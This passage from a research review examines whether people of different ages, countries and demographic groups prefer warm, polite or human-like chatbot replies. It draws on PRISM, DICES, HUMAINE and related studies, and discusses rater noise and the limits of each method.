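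Company experts can also differ from raters. Google's safety experts judged 30% of the DICES-350 conversations unsafe when the majority of raters had judged them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. A model trained on the experts' labels would therefore learn stricter standards than those of the majority of raters.

Each DICES conversation has only one final reply. If one group judged rude replies unsafe more often than other groups did, its members might be objecting to the rudeness or to the subjects on which the chatbot tended to be rude. To isolate the effect of manner, a researcher would need to show raters the same conversation with a warm, a formal and a curt final reply, all with the same content.

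## What PRISM shows about preferences for a warm or human-like tone

PRISM's participants talked to chatbots themselves and scored the replies, whereas the raters behind POPQUORN and DICES judged other people's emails and conversations. This makes PRISM much closer to how developers collect preference labels. PRISM also links each score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Nobody asked the participants how warm or polite the replies were, so the evidence about tone comes from what they wrote in their own words and from analyses of which replies they preferred.

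### The conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them filled in a survey, and 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with chatbots. They were each asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people around them would disagree on.

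For each opening message, the software picked four of 21 language models at random and showed their replies together. The participant scored each reply on the slider, whose 1 to 100 scale was hidden. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to score at each turn. The researchers didn't tell participants what makes a reply good, so they could follow their own taste.

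The researchers instructed every model to keep replies to about 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the scores. Most models went over, and the average reply had 89 words. The limit may still have made replies less warm. The warm reply to the student who failed an anatomy exam has 36 words, and 19 of them come before any advice. A model instructed to be brief might leave those 19 words out.

PRISM's sample is broad but uneven. Nearly half of the 1,500 participants were recruited in the US and the UK, and about 65% of participants were White. Kirk and colleagues recruited 88 people in South Africa, 13 in Germany and 18 through a single study covering Asia. PRISM therefore offers little evidence on whether Germans and Americans want different kinds of sympathy from a chatbot. Almost all the conversations were in English, so the choice between *du* and *Sie*, or between Japanese verb forms,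 never came up.

### What participants said they wanted

In the survey, participants rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, fluent, helpful, safe, creative, diverse, aligned with their values, and personalised. The list had no item for warmth or politeness. After each conversation, participants used most of the same list to explain why they had picked the winning model. Someone who picked a model because it seemed kind could record that only under "helpful" or in a comment.

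Before the conversations, participants wrote a few sentences of instructions for an ideal AI. Kirk and colleagues name factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness as the main themes. Among the most common adjectives, "factual" appeared 221 times, "human" 106, "friendly" 99, "polite" 79 and "respectful" 66. At most 7% of participants used the word "friendly", though others surely asked for the same thing in different words.

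The question offered "professional assistance" as an example of a context, which may have led some participants to mention professionalism. Some of the 106 uses of "human" come from instructions that the AI should not pretend to be human or have human emotions, so the word does not always indicate a preference for a human-like chatbot.

The 332 participants who added their own attribute to the fixed list were split in the same way. Some wanted responses that sounded more human, while others wanted the AI to be open about lacking human feelings. Several asked for short or even "blunt" replies. Participants also often mentioned empathy when describing their own values, but many people who appreciate empathy in a friend don't want it from software.

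Participants also commented on each conversation after it ended. "Human" appeared 173 times in these 8,011 comments and "personal" 145 times. Neither "friendly" nor "polite" was among the 20 most common adjectives, the least common of which appeared 127 times. As a share of all words, "friendly" was less than half as common in the comments as in the instructions for an ideal AI.

Perhaps people care about friendliness more when they imagine a chatbot than when they use one. Or nearly all the replies may have been polite enough that nobody remarked on it, much as Ide's account of politeness would predict. Either way, stated wishes are a poor guide to choices here, since the importance participants gave an attribute in the survey correlated only weakly with how much they later said it had influenced them.

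Kirk and colleagues did not break their word counts down by age, country or any other trait, so the counts show that people disagree about human-like chatbots, but not whether the disagreement is related to their backgrounds. The texts and profiles are public, so another researcher could check.

### What raised and lowered the scores

To see why some models did better than others, Kirk and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores of 30,049 opening replies. Leaving out the terms for formatting, it was roughly:

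score = 50.0 + 0.027 × characters + 2.6 × question − 2.3 × disclaimer − 9.0 × refusal − 3.6 × name + error

The "question" variable is 1 if the reply ended with a question mark, as in "Would you like to know more?", and 0 otherwise. "Disclaimer" marks replies with stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", "refusal" marks replies with phrases such as "I cannot engage with", and "name" marks replies that mentioned a model or its maker.

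A 300-character reply with none of these features has a predicted score of about 58. Ending with a question raises that score to 61, while a disclaimer lowers it to 56 and a refusal lowers it to 49. Some phrases, such as "I don't hold personal opinions", counted as both a disclaimer and a refusal, and a reply containing one has a predicted score of 47.

The closing question is the closest to warmth in this list, since it shows interest in the user. But its estimated effect is only as large as that of 97 extra characters of text, and the interest may not have been what people liked. The regression does not control for the model, the participant or the topic, so if people liked a model for its knowledge and it also tended to end with questions, the regression would attribute some of that preference to the questions.

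The regression accounts for 6% of the variation in scores (R-squared = 0.06). The rest reflects everything else, including whether the reply was right, what the conversation was about and who was scoring. The regression also gives only one average effect for each feature, so it can't show whether that effect differs between groups of raters.

### Scoring a text for human-like tone

Counting stock phrases captures only a little of a reply's manner. The GPT-2 score for human-like tone from Cheng and colleagues takes in more of it. If s is the text and P is a probability according to GPT-2, the score is:

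T(s) = log [ (P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)) / P("It said" + s) ]

For "Hello!", GPT-2 gives probabilities for "He said Hello!", "She said Hello!" and "It said Hello!". Suppose these are 4, 5 and 3 in a million. The ratio of "he" and "she" combined to "it" is 9 to 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. These probabilities are invented, but the real score for "Hello!" is also above zero. Computer code scores below zero because people rarely say it aloud. The researchers averaged each probability over 100 runs and used only the first 300 characters of each text.

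To check the score, four students labelled samples of text as human-like or not, and as warm or cold. They agreed well on human-like tone and moderately on warmth. Texts that most of them called human-like had higher scores on average. The students knew about the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what "human-like" means.

Human-like tone and warmth correlated at only 0.45, so findings about one apply only loosely to the other. Human-like tone had a stronger, negative correlation (−0.80) with a score for social status. That score compares how probable a text is after "He commanded" and similar phrases with how probable it is after "He pleaded", "He mentioned" or "He asked". By this measure, human-like replies tend to sound as if they come from someone with little power over the listener.

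### Less human-like replies won

Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to the same messages in PRISM and four other datasets, with more than 400,000 examples in all. On average, the preferred replies were less human-like, less warm, more distant and higher in status. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains a language model's judgments instead of people's, but the pattern also held in the other four.

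The gap was widest in PRISM, at about 4%. The average score there was probably 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones, which means they were about 1.04 and 1.08 times as probable after "He said" or "She said" as after "It said". (The paper's text gives the two scores the other way round, but that contradicts its conclusion.) With a gap this small, many people could still have preferred the more human-like reply, and the gap doesn't prove that tone was the reason for the choice. Less human-like replies also tend to be more analytical and use longer words, and a rater may simply have wanted the information.

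The topic made some difference. In PRISM's greetings, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like than the rejected ones, though this could be due to chance. Eight people who typed "hello" received the same friendly reply, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", but their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100.

Even among Chatbot Arena replies that gave life advice, the preferred ones were less human-like than the rejected ones, although life advice was more human-like overall than replies about coding. The rater who disliked an AI implying that it was sorry was looking at replies to a parent who wanted to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The reply this rater chose recommended sensitivity towards the child but offered the parent no condolences. A single comment can't show how most bereaved people would feel, and the rater wasn't the parent.

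The stronger preference for a less human-like tone in PRISM may come more from its topics than its participants. Cheng and colleagues had raters in the US compare replies from their less human-like model with replies from the original. The raters preferred the less human-like replies by 44% to 35% on messages from PRISM, 40% to 35% on messages from Chatbot Arena, and 38% to 37% on messages from UltraFeedback. All the raters came from one pool, so any real difference between these margins is more likely to come from the messages than from the raters.

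For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also used DPO to train a language model on 500 preference pairs drawn at random from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, without selecting for tone. The model became less human-like after training. Pooled preference labels can therefore change a model's manner even when nobody intends it. However, some of the labels came from a machine, and we can't tell from the experiment whose preferences the model learned.

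### Why people might dislike disclaimers too

These results seem at first to conflict with the lower ratings for disclaimers. "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" reminds users that they are talking to a machine, so people who rate it lower might seem to want a more human chatbot.

A reply can deny being human and still sound human, because pronouns, especially "I", are among the features most strongly associated with a high score for human-like tone. One of the PRISM pairs that Cheng and colleagues print is about trans women in women's sports. The rejected reply begins "I do not have a definitive view", while the preferred one begins by describing the debate. The preferred reply scored lower for human-like tone, even though the rejected one was more open about having no opinion. Both results make sense if participants wanted to read about the subject and not the chatbot.

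Whether people prefer a reply with an AI disclaimer can also depend on the other reply. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, a user asked two models how old they were. One answered that it was 30 years old, and the other that it was an AI with no physical form. The user preferred the second answer, presumably because the first was false.

The bonus for a closing question is harder to explain, because "Would you like to know more?" is something a helpful person might say. The 300-character limit may partly explain it. An 89-word reply usually runs well over 300 characters, so its last sentence doesn't affect its score for human-like tone. Participants could have disliked pleasantries at the start of a reply and still liked a question at the end.

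### No difference by age, gender or race

Cheng and colleagues also used PRISM's profiles to test whether the preference for less human-like replies varied with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models, and found no statistically significant differences. This is the most direct evidence in PRISM on whether groups want different manners from a chatbot, but the paper covers it in only a few sentences and gives no estimates for separate groups.

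Country is missing from that list, but PRISM contains hints of regional differences. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models separately by where participants were born. Mistral-7b, a small model from the French company Mistral, rose seven places among people from Africa, and Meta's Llama-2-7b fell seven places among people from Asia. They also found that choosing a model for everyone based on one group's ratings tended to leave others less satisfied. These differences could as easily have come from the topics people raised or the accuracy of the answers as from tone.

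In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why two regional groups had unusual preferences. Their method starts with pairs of replies, each marked with the one that was chosen. A language model proposes rules that might explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The software merges similar rules, tests how often each one picks the chosen reply, and keeps the best. A language model then uses those rules to predict people's choices.

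One group favoured Mistral-7b and the other disliked Llama-2-7b, so they were presumably the African and Asian participants. The researchers took 30 pairs in which the first group had preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second had rejected Llama-2-7b. The first group's rules mostly favoured concise replies, while the second group's were more varied but often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each group's rules predicted its own choices better than the other group's rules did.

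That success means little, because Findeis and colleagues tested each set of rules on the same choices that had produced it. They had too few pairs to set any aside for testing, and rules fitted to 30 choices will usually explain those 30 fairly well.

A bigger problem is that the pairs selected for the first group include only those that Mistral-7b won. If its replies were usually shorter than its rivals', the rule "choose the concise reply" would predict nearly all of those wins, whether or not the participants cared about length. The same rule might work equally well for Europeans who chose Mistral-7b. A fair test would include pairs that Mistral-7b lost and apply the same rules to people from other regions.

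The regional difference, if it is real, concerns length, which doesn't determine how warm a reply is. A preference for short replies might still reduce warmth in practice, since pleasantries are easy to cut.

Findeis and colleagues also tested rules on 7,490 choices from across PRISM. When one reply put neutrality ahead of information more than the other did, raters chose it 58% of the time, compared with 41% in Chatbot Arena. This fits PRISM raters' lean towards an impersonal tone, although a language model labelled which reply was more neutral.

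### How much the null result rules out

The null result is evidence against a simple split by gender or age, in which one group likes a human-like tone and the other dislikes it. Men and women each made up about half of PRISM's participants. If they had strongly opposed preferences, a dataset large enough to reveal an overall gap of 4% would probably have shown it.

The test could easily have missed smaller differences. The 3% gap among greetings was not statistically significant, so a gap of that size within a small ethnic or age group might not have been either. The test also seems to have been about human-like tone, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it covered the separate score for warmth. Two groups could feel the same about human-sounding replies and still differ over how much sympathy they want. None of the scores measured politeness or formality.

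Because GPT-2 is based on American English, the score may also fail to detect replies that sound warm to South African or Indian readers, which would hide any preference those readers have for such replies.

Participants also chose their own topics, and their choices varied with age. People aged 55 and over were more likely than those under 25 to ask about elections, and less likely to ask about relationships or finding a job. If older people want more sympathy than younger ones when something has gone wrong, they would have had fewer chances to show that preference in PRISM, and a comparison across all topics could miss the difference.

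Finally, participants could choose only among replies that 21 models wrote in 2023. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers had already tuned these models to particular norms, which hides some group preferences. If all four replies to a message express about the same amount of sympathy, people who want more and people who want less may choose the same one. Participants also never compared two replies with the same content but different manners, like the replies to the student. People from different countries might agree that an answer about abortion should leave out the chatbot's feelings, yet disagree about whether "I'm so sorry" belongs in a reply to someone who has just failed an exam.

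## Age, country and rater pool in other studies of chatbot users

PRISM found no detectable difference by age, gender or race in how human-like participants wanted a chatbot to sound. But it had few participants from most countries, and its topics leaned towards values and controversies. Other studies have covered more people, more countries and lighter subjects. Some of them only asked people what they would want, and those results should be read with caution because what PRISM's participants said they wanted did not predict their choices well.

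### Age differences in HUMAINE

The largest of these studies, HUMAINE, compares 28 language models using the judgments of 23,404 people in the US and the UK (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Participants were recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in each country. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model, or called a tie, on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, conversational flow, trust and safety, and overall winner.

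Communication style is the closest of these to warmth and politeness. It covers a model's language, tone and personality, but also whether its answers are suitably detailed.

A language model checked the messages during each conversation and warned participants who seemed to be making little effort, for example by sending single words. The cooks who typed little more than "next" to their assistant might have been warned too. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings, which ended their participation, but the warnings may have led others to write more than they normally would.

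To rank the models, the researchers estimated a skill for each one, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. In simplified form, model A's advantage over model B is:

advantage = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustment for A − adjustment for B)

chance that A wins = e^advantage / (e^advantage + e^−advantage + ν)

The last term, ν, controls how common ties are. Suppose A's skill is 0.2 higher than B's and ν is also 0.2. A rater whose adjustments are zero would pick A 55% of the time, B 37% of the time, and call a tie otherwise. If older raters' adjustments favour B by 0.3, A's advantage among them is −0.1, so they would pick A 41% of the time and B 50%.

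If a group rates every model higher or lower by the same amount, that shift cancels out in this formula. The remaining differences are interactions between groups and whole models, so they don't identify which features of a model a group likes.

Age divided participants most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older participants.

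Ranks can exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in preference could move one of them several places. But random error also affects the ethnic and political rankings, so it doesn't easily explain why the figure for age is about twice as large.

These rank changes come from the overall ranking. For communication style, Petrova and colleagues give only the share of ties, which was between 17% and 20% in every age group. For task performance, the share of ties rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest. All ages were therefore about equally likely to prefer one model's style to the other's, but younger people may, for example, have picked the chatty model and older people the formal one. The ratings are public, so another researcher could rank the models on communication style separately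 for each age group.

Even that ranking would mix tone with the amount of detail. The researchers say their five dimensions may miss empathy and humour.

The age difference in the overall ranking could also have little to do with tone. Magistral Medium ranked second for the flow of conversation but twelfth for trust and safety, and younger participants may have cared more about flow. Topics could also matter, because participants chose their own and the formula doesn't account for them. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations. Only 10.5% were requests for personal advice, like the message from the student who failed an anatomy exam.

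All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and supplied the participants for HUMAINE. The company stands to gain if AI developers decide they need more representative samples, which is a reason to read the paper's wording closely. For example, the paper describes an increase in overall ties from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest as a 29% rise in indecisiveness.

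### What people say they want from AI

HUMAINE covers only two countries, both English-speaking. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) surveyed Chinese, European American and African American participants. The Chinese participants cared more about feeling connected to AI and less about controlling it. After adjustment for demographics and familiarity with AI, European Americans rated the importance of connection about 1.25 points lower than Chinese participants did, and African Americans rated it about 0.78 points lower. European Americans also more strongly preferred AI that has no emotions and doesn't need care. Age and gender had no clear effect on any of these answers.

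Feeling connected to a chatbot is different from liking warm wording, since someone might feel connected to a chatbot that follows their problems closely and still dislike one that gushes.

Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) asked more directly about companionship in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, which reports two studies with 1,659 participants in total. In the first, 675 university students imagined talking to a chatbot. Relative to a conversation with a person, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot conversation more than students with a European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with a chatbot. The researchers attribute the cultural differences to East Asian participants' stronger tendency to see human qualities in technology. Exposure to social chatbots did not fully account for the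 differences, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*.

None of these participants reacted to an actual reply. They had to imagine how the chatbot would talk to them, and a Chinese student and a Canadian one may have pictured quite different conversations. Their answers can show how much they like the idea of a friendly chatbot, but not how many sympathetic sentences they would want from it after failing an exam.

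### Reactions to a real conversation

In the first experiment of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They then rated how humanlike it seemed, from 1 ("completely machine-like") to 5 ("completely humanlike").

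The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the US, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The presence of Japan and South Korea in the lower-scoring group fits poorly with the idea that East Asians see more human qualities in technology. However, rating one chatbot is a narrower test than measuring a general tendency, and each country except the US had only 100 participants.

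Ratings of how human-like the chatbot seemed rose with age until roughly 50, according to the published coefficients, and then fell. A 50-year-old would rate the chatbot about half a point higher than a 20-year-old would. Men's and women's ratings did not differ. These ratings measure perception, so we cannot tell from them which age group would like a human-like chatbot more.

Most participants (76%) said they would like a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used, whereas in PRISM the less human-like replies tended to win. The two results may concern different things. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of the first study's participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 22.5% its speed. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy and fewer than 0.5% warmth. Many of those who wanted a more human-like chatbot may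 have wanted one that follows a conversation better, without wanting more sympathy from it.

A further experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries, varied the chatbot's design and sociability. The design change gave the chatbot a name, a human emoji for a picture, an informal writing style with colloquialisms and emojis, and replies that varied in speed and length. The sociability change was an instruction to be warm and empathic, ask friendly follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Each participant used one of four versions.

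| Version | Change in "humanlike" rating, compared with the plain version |
|---|---|
| Informal, human-looking design only | +0.20 |
| Warmth and sociability only | +0.18 |
| Both | +0.39 |

The experiment separates warmth from informality better than the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, which combined them in every rewritten reply. The warm version without the informal design is closest to a formal but kind letter. The separation is incomplete because the informal design also changed the name, picture and timing.

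Across all six countries, people wrote more to the version with both changes than to the plain one, by 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size). This means a randomly chosen user of the human-like version would write more than a randomly chosen user of the plain version about 57% of the time. The human-like chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged people to do the same. In a game where participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, trust differed by only 0.002 standard deviations.

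Results differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased how much people wrote, their wish to use AI again, their reported trust and their sense of the AI as a friend. In Japan, it reduced the last three. These reductions came from people who used the version with the informal design and no added warmth, so they are evidence about emojis, casual wording and a human name, but little evidence about whether Japanese users dislike sympathy.

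Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may have found the humanlike features inauthentic. Users may instead have taken the casual Japanese as a mistake, which would fit Ide's account of politeness. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the wording changed along with everything else in the design.

The reversal could also be partly due to chance. The researchers compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. Even if none of the versions had an effect, about five comparisons would pass the usual test of statistical significance. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers call the country results exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any one country.

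The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, and conclude that human-like design is not risky in itself. They limit this conclusion to everyday conversations and acknowledge that people seeking emotional support might react differently.

Two experiments from 2026 compared warmer and plainer chatbots and looked at differences between users. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find an embassy on a map with help from either a friendly or a direct chatbot. The friendly one left people more satisfied, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this effect depended on gender. The friendly chatbot sometimes added local tips, so its tone may not fully explain the higher satisfaction.

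In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer quiz questions with a warm or a neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. Whether they checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots. Trusting users may therefore check less whatever the chatbot's tone, though warmth could still affect trusting and sceptical users equally.

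### Informality and jokes across rater pools

Differences also appear between whole datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for features that predict raters' choices, without choosing the features in advance. They converted each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small neural network to describe these differences using 32 recurring features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model put the features into words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed a reply's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

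| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 |

Raters in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with chatbots from the AI company Anthropic, tended to reject informality and jokes. The Reddit data differ from both datasets in the messages people sent and the replies available, as well as in who chose between them, so this result alone doesn't show that Reddit users have more relaxed manners.

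PRISM's participants often wrote about subjects such as abortion, where a joke would put many people off. The PRISM feature also combines formality with neutrality, so some participants who had no objection to slang may have chosen formal, neutral replies because they disliked partisan language.

Reddit's replies come from people, so an anecdote about failing an anatomy exam can be encouraging there because the writer has failed one too. A chatbot would have to make the anecdote up. The people who vote on Reddit are also mostly onlookers, who can enjoy a joke about the exam without needing to know when the resit is. The student does need to know, and may not enjoy the joke. The same person could vote for the joke on Reddit and reject it from a chatbot, so the datasets could differ without any difference in culture.

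The available replies also limit which preferences a dataset can reveal. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, received the same instructions as PRISM's participants. But PRISM's replies came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give replies with diverse values. As a result, Movva and colleagues found plenty of variation in tone in PRISM but mostly variation in content in Community Alignment.

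Replies that ended with a question tended to score slightly higher in PRISM. But in a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, Findeis and colleagues found that replies ending with a follow-up question were slightly less likely to win. Chatbot Arena and PRISM differ in topics as well as raters.

To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers need to show the same pairs of replies to different people. In MultiPref, another dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs. The researchers scored how strongly each trait was associated with raters' choices, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. More formal language scored 0.10 and 0.11 in two sets of expert judgments, and 0.12 and 0.13 in two sets from non-experts. Both groups slightly favoured formality, by nearly the same amount. People of different ages or nationalities might still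 disagree about these pairs, because this comparison groups raters only by expertise.

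## How much of the disagreement demographic groups explain

Two groups of raters can differ clearly on average even when most of the disagreement is within each group. Every older age band in POPQUORN gave emails higher politeness scores on average than the youngest raters did, but many 60-year-olds may still have scored them lower than many 20-year-olds did. A rater's group matters more when the difference between groups is large compared with everything else that makes scores vary.

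### Four reasons why scores differ

A multilevel model treats ratings as belonging to people, and people as belonging to groups. A simple one writes each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + text + group + person + noise

"Text" is how much more or less polite raters in general find this email than the average email. "Group" is how far the rater's group rates above or below the overall average, and "person" is how far the rater rates above or below their group's average. "Noise" is everything left over, such as the effect of the rater's mood that day.

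Statisticians measure how much each part matters by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance. Here is an invented example for ratings from 1 to 5.

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.40 | 40% |
| Group | 0.01 | 1% |
| Person | 0.15 | 15% |
| Noise | 0.44 | 44% |

The two groups are equal in size, and their averages differ by 0.2 points. Each group's average is 0.1 points from the overall average, so the group variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01.

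With 250 raters in each group and 50 emails per rater, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million studies, so the difference is almost certainly real. But in a random pair with one rater from each group, the rater from the more generous group would rate more generously only about 64% of the time.

The coefficients in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* allow a rough version of this calculation for POPQUORN. Gender, race, age and education together would produce a variance of about 0.016 if the raters were spread evenly across the age bands. The published margins of error imply an unexplained variance of about 1, so these four characteristics probably account for less than 2% of the variation in politeness ratings. The regression has no terms for individual raters, so it can't separate their personal habits from noise in the remaining variation.

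### Predicting one rater's scores

Another way to compare groups with individuals is to test whether knowing a rater's demographic group or knowing who the rater is helps more in predicting their ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison using 111,780 judgments by 5,002 people in the US of whether online comments were toxic. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

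The basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each rater, which learned that rater's habits from about 22 judgments. A second version added a layer for each demographic group. A third had the same extra layers, but with raters assigned to groups at random, to test whether any improvement came from the demographic information or just from the larger model. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to toxic and non-toxic judgments.

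| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Ages 25 to 34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

None of the differences between the versions were statistically significant. For the youngest raters, real and random groups both raised the score by about a point.

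This experiment shows that demographic information adds little once a model has examples of a person's own judgments, but the information could still be useful when nothing else is known about the person. Orlikowski and colleagues tested only one characteristic at a time, so they could have missed an effect specific to, say, older women.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later addressed both points in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Meta's Llama 3, with an output layer of the kind used in reward models, to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including POPQUORN's politeness ratings and DICES-350's safety ratings. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (race, age, gender and education), an identification number for the rater, or both.

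When the model predicted how raters it had seen in training would score new texts, demographic details improved its accuracy slightly in all five datasets. Each rater's identification number improved accuracy much more, and adding demographic details to the number did not substantially improve it further. The number also helped the model predict how much raters would disagree about a text.

The researchers then tested the model on people whose ratings were not in its training data, including 102 of POPQUORN's politeness raters. Demographic details now gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how age or education affects politeness ratings, it should have applied this to new people.

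The slight gain for familiar raters seems to have come from recognising individuals. The politeness data include 24 White women in their sixties with a college degree but only one Asian woman of the same age and education, so her demographic details are enough to identify her. Across the five datasets, demographic details helped mostly with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique, and gave no consistent gain for the most common combinations.

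However, before any training on the ratings, adding a rater's demographic details to the prompt improved Llama 3's politeness predictions by about 3 points out of 100. In the other four datasets, the details made little difference to predictions or slightly worsened them. Llama 3 may have learned a real connection between background and politeness from its general training. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographic details improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse, so whether demographic details help may depend on the data and the type of model.

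The failure to predict new raters' scores is compatible with the group differences in POPQUORN. The model had to predict an exact score from 1 to 5. If one group's average for an email is 3.2 and another's is 3.4, the best prediction is probably 3 for both. Knowing a rater's group would then improve hardly any predictions, even though the 0.2-point difference is real.

The large gain from knowing the individual rater may partly reflect how people use the rating scale. A model that knows who is rating can learn that the person gives high scores to everything, which would not affect their choice between two replies. These experiments show that individuals differ in how they rate texts by more than their demographics would predict. The same is plausibly true of how much warmth people want, but the experiments did not test it.

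### Country and values in Europe

All the raters in these two experiments lived in the US, so neither experiment could test the effect of country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared country with other characteristics in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, but they studied values rather than manner. They used survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel on subjects such as climate change, trust and the rights of same-sex couples. They put the same questions to ten language models and scored how closely each model's answers matched each person's.

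To score each question, the researchers divided the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 4, the score was 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The researchers averaged these scores over the questions that every model answered.

Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics explained together, including age, gender, education, income and religion. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, which left more than half of the variation unexplained.

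How much country explained depended on the questions. On 21 questions about basic personal values, which asked people how much they resembled a person described briefly, country explained much less than on the wider set for most of the models, and less than the social characteristics did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set may partly capture a country's political climate and media. Nobody knows whether people's preferences for warmth in a chatbot vary more like their political opinions or their personal values.

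These percentages also can't be compared directly with the 2% estimate for POPQUORN. Each person's score in the European study is an average over dozens of answers, which removes much of the noise, while the POPQUORN estimate concerns single ratings. In the invented example above, the same 0.2-point group difference accounts for 1% of the variation in single ratings but about 6% of the variation in raters' averages over 50 emails.

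### The same reply, scored twice

Researchers can measure noise directly only if people score the same reply more than once. This occasionally happened by accident in PRISM. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found one participant who typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same reply from the same model ("Hi there! How can I help you today?"), and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

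That range is wider than the one from eight PRISM participants, who scored a similar greeting from 21 to 100, so some of their disagreement could be noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which a participant gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. They started with pairs of similar exchanges whose scores differed by at least 15 points, then kept those with the same message, reply and model. Because they selected for inconsistency, we can't use these cases to estimate how often people are inconsistent. They also found that a typical participant's scores differed by 15 points or more in 56% of similar pairs, but those pairs were not limited to identical replies.

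The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the participant had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed a judgment on the spot. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Some of these cases have a simpler explanation. PRISM showed four opening replies together, so a greeting could have scored lower when a better one appeared beside it. The participant might have had a stable preference and used the slider to show which reply was best. Participants also never saw the numbers, so it would have been hard to repeat a score exactly.

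Noise in ratings does not seem to depend on the rater's demographic group. In a separate dataset of ratings of harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a subject such as privacy or self-harm, relative to their scores overall. Age, gender, race, education and income predicted almost none of the differences in this measure, though with only 97 people the analysis could have missed small effects. If noise is similar across groups, it is more likely to hide a real difference between them than to create a false one.

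### How small a difference a study could detect

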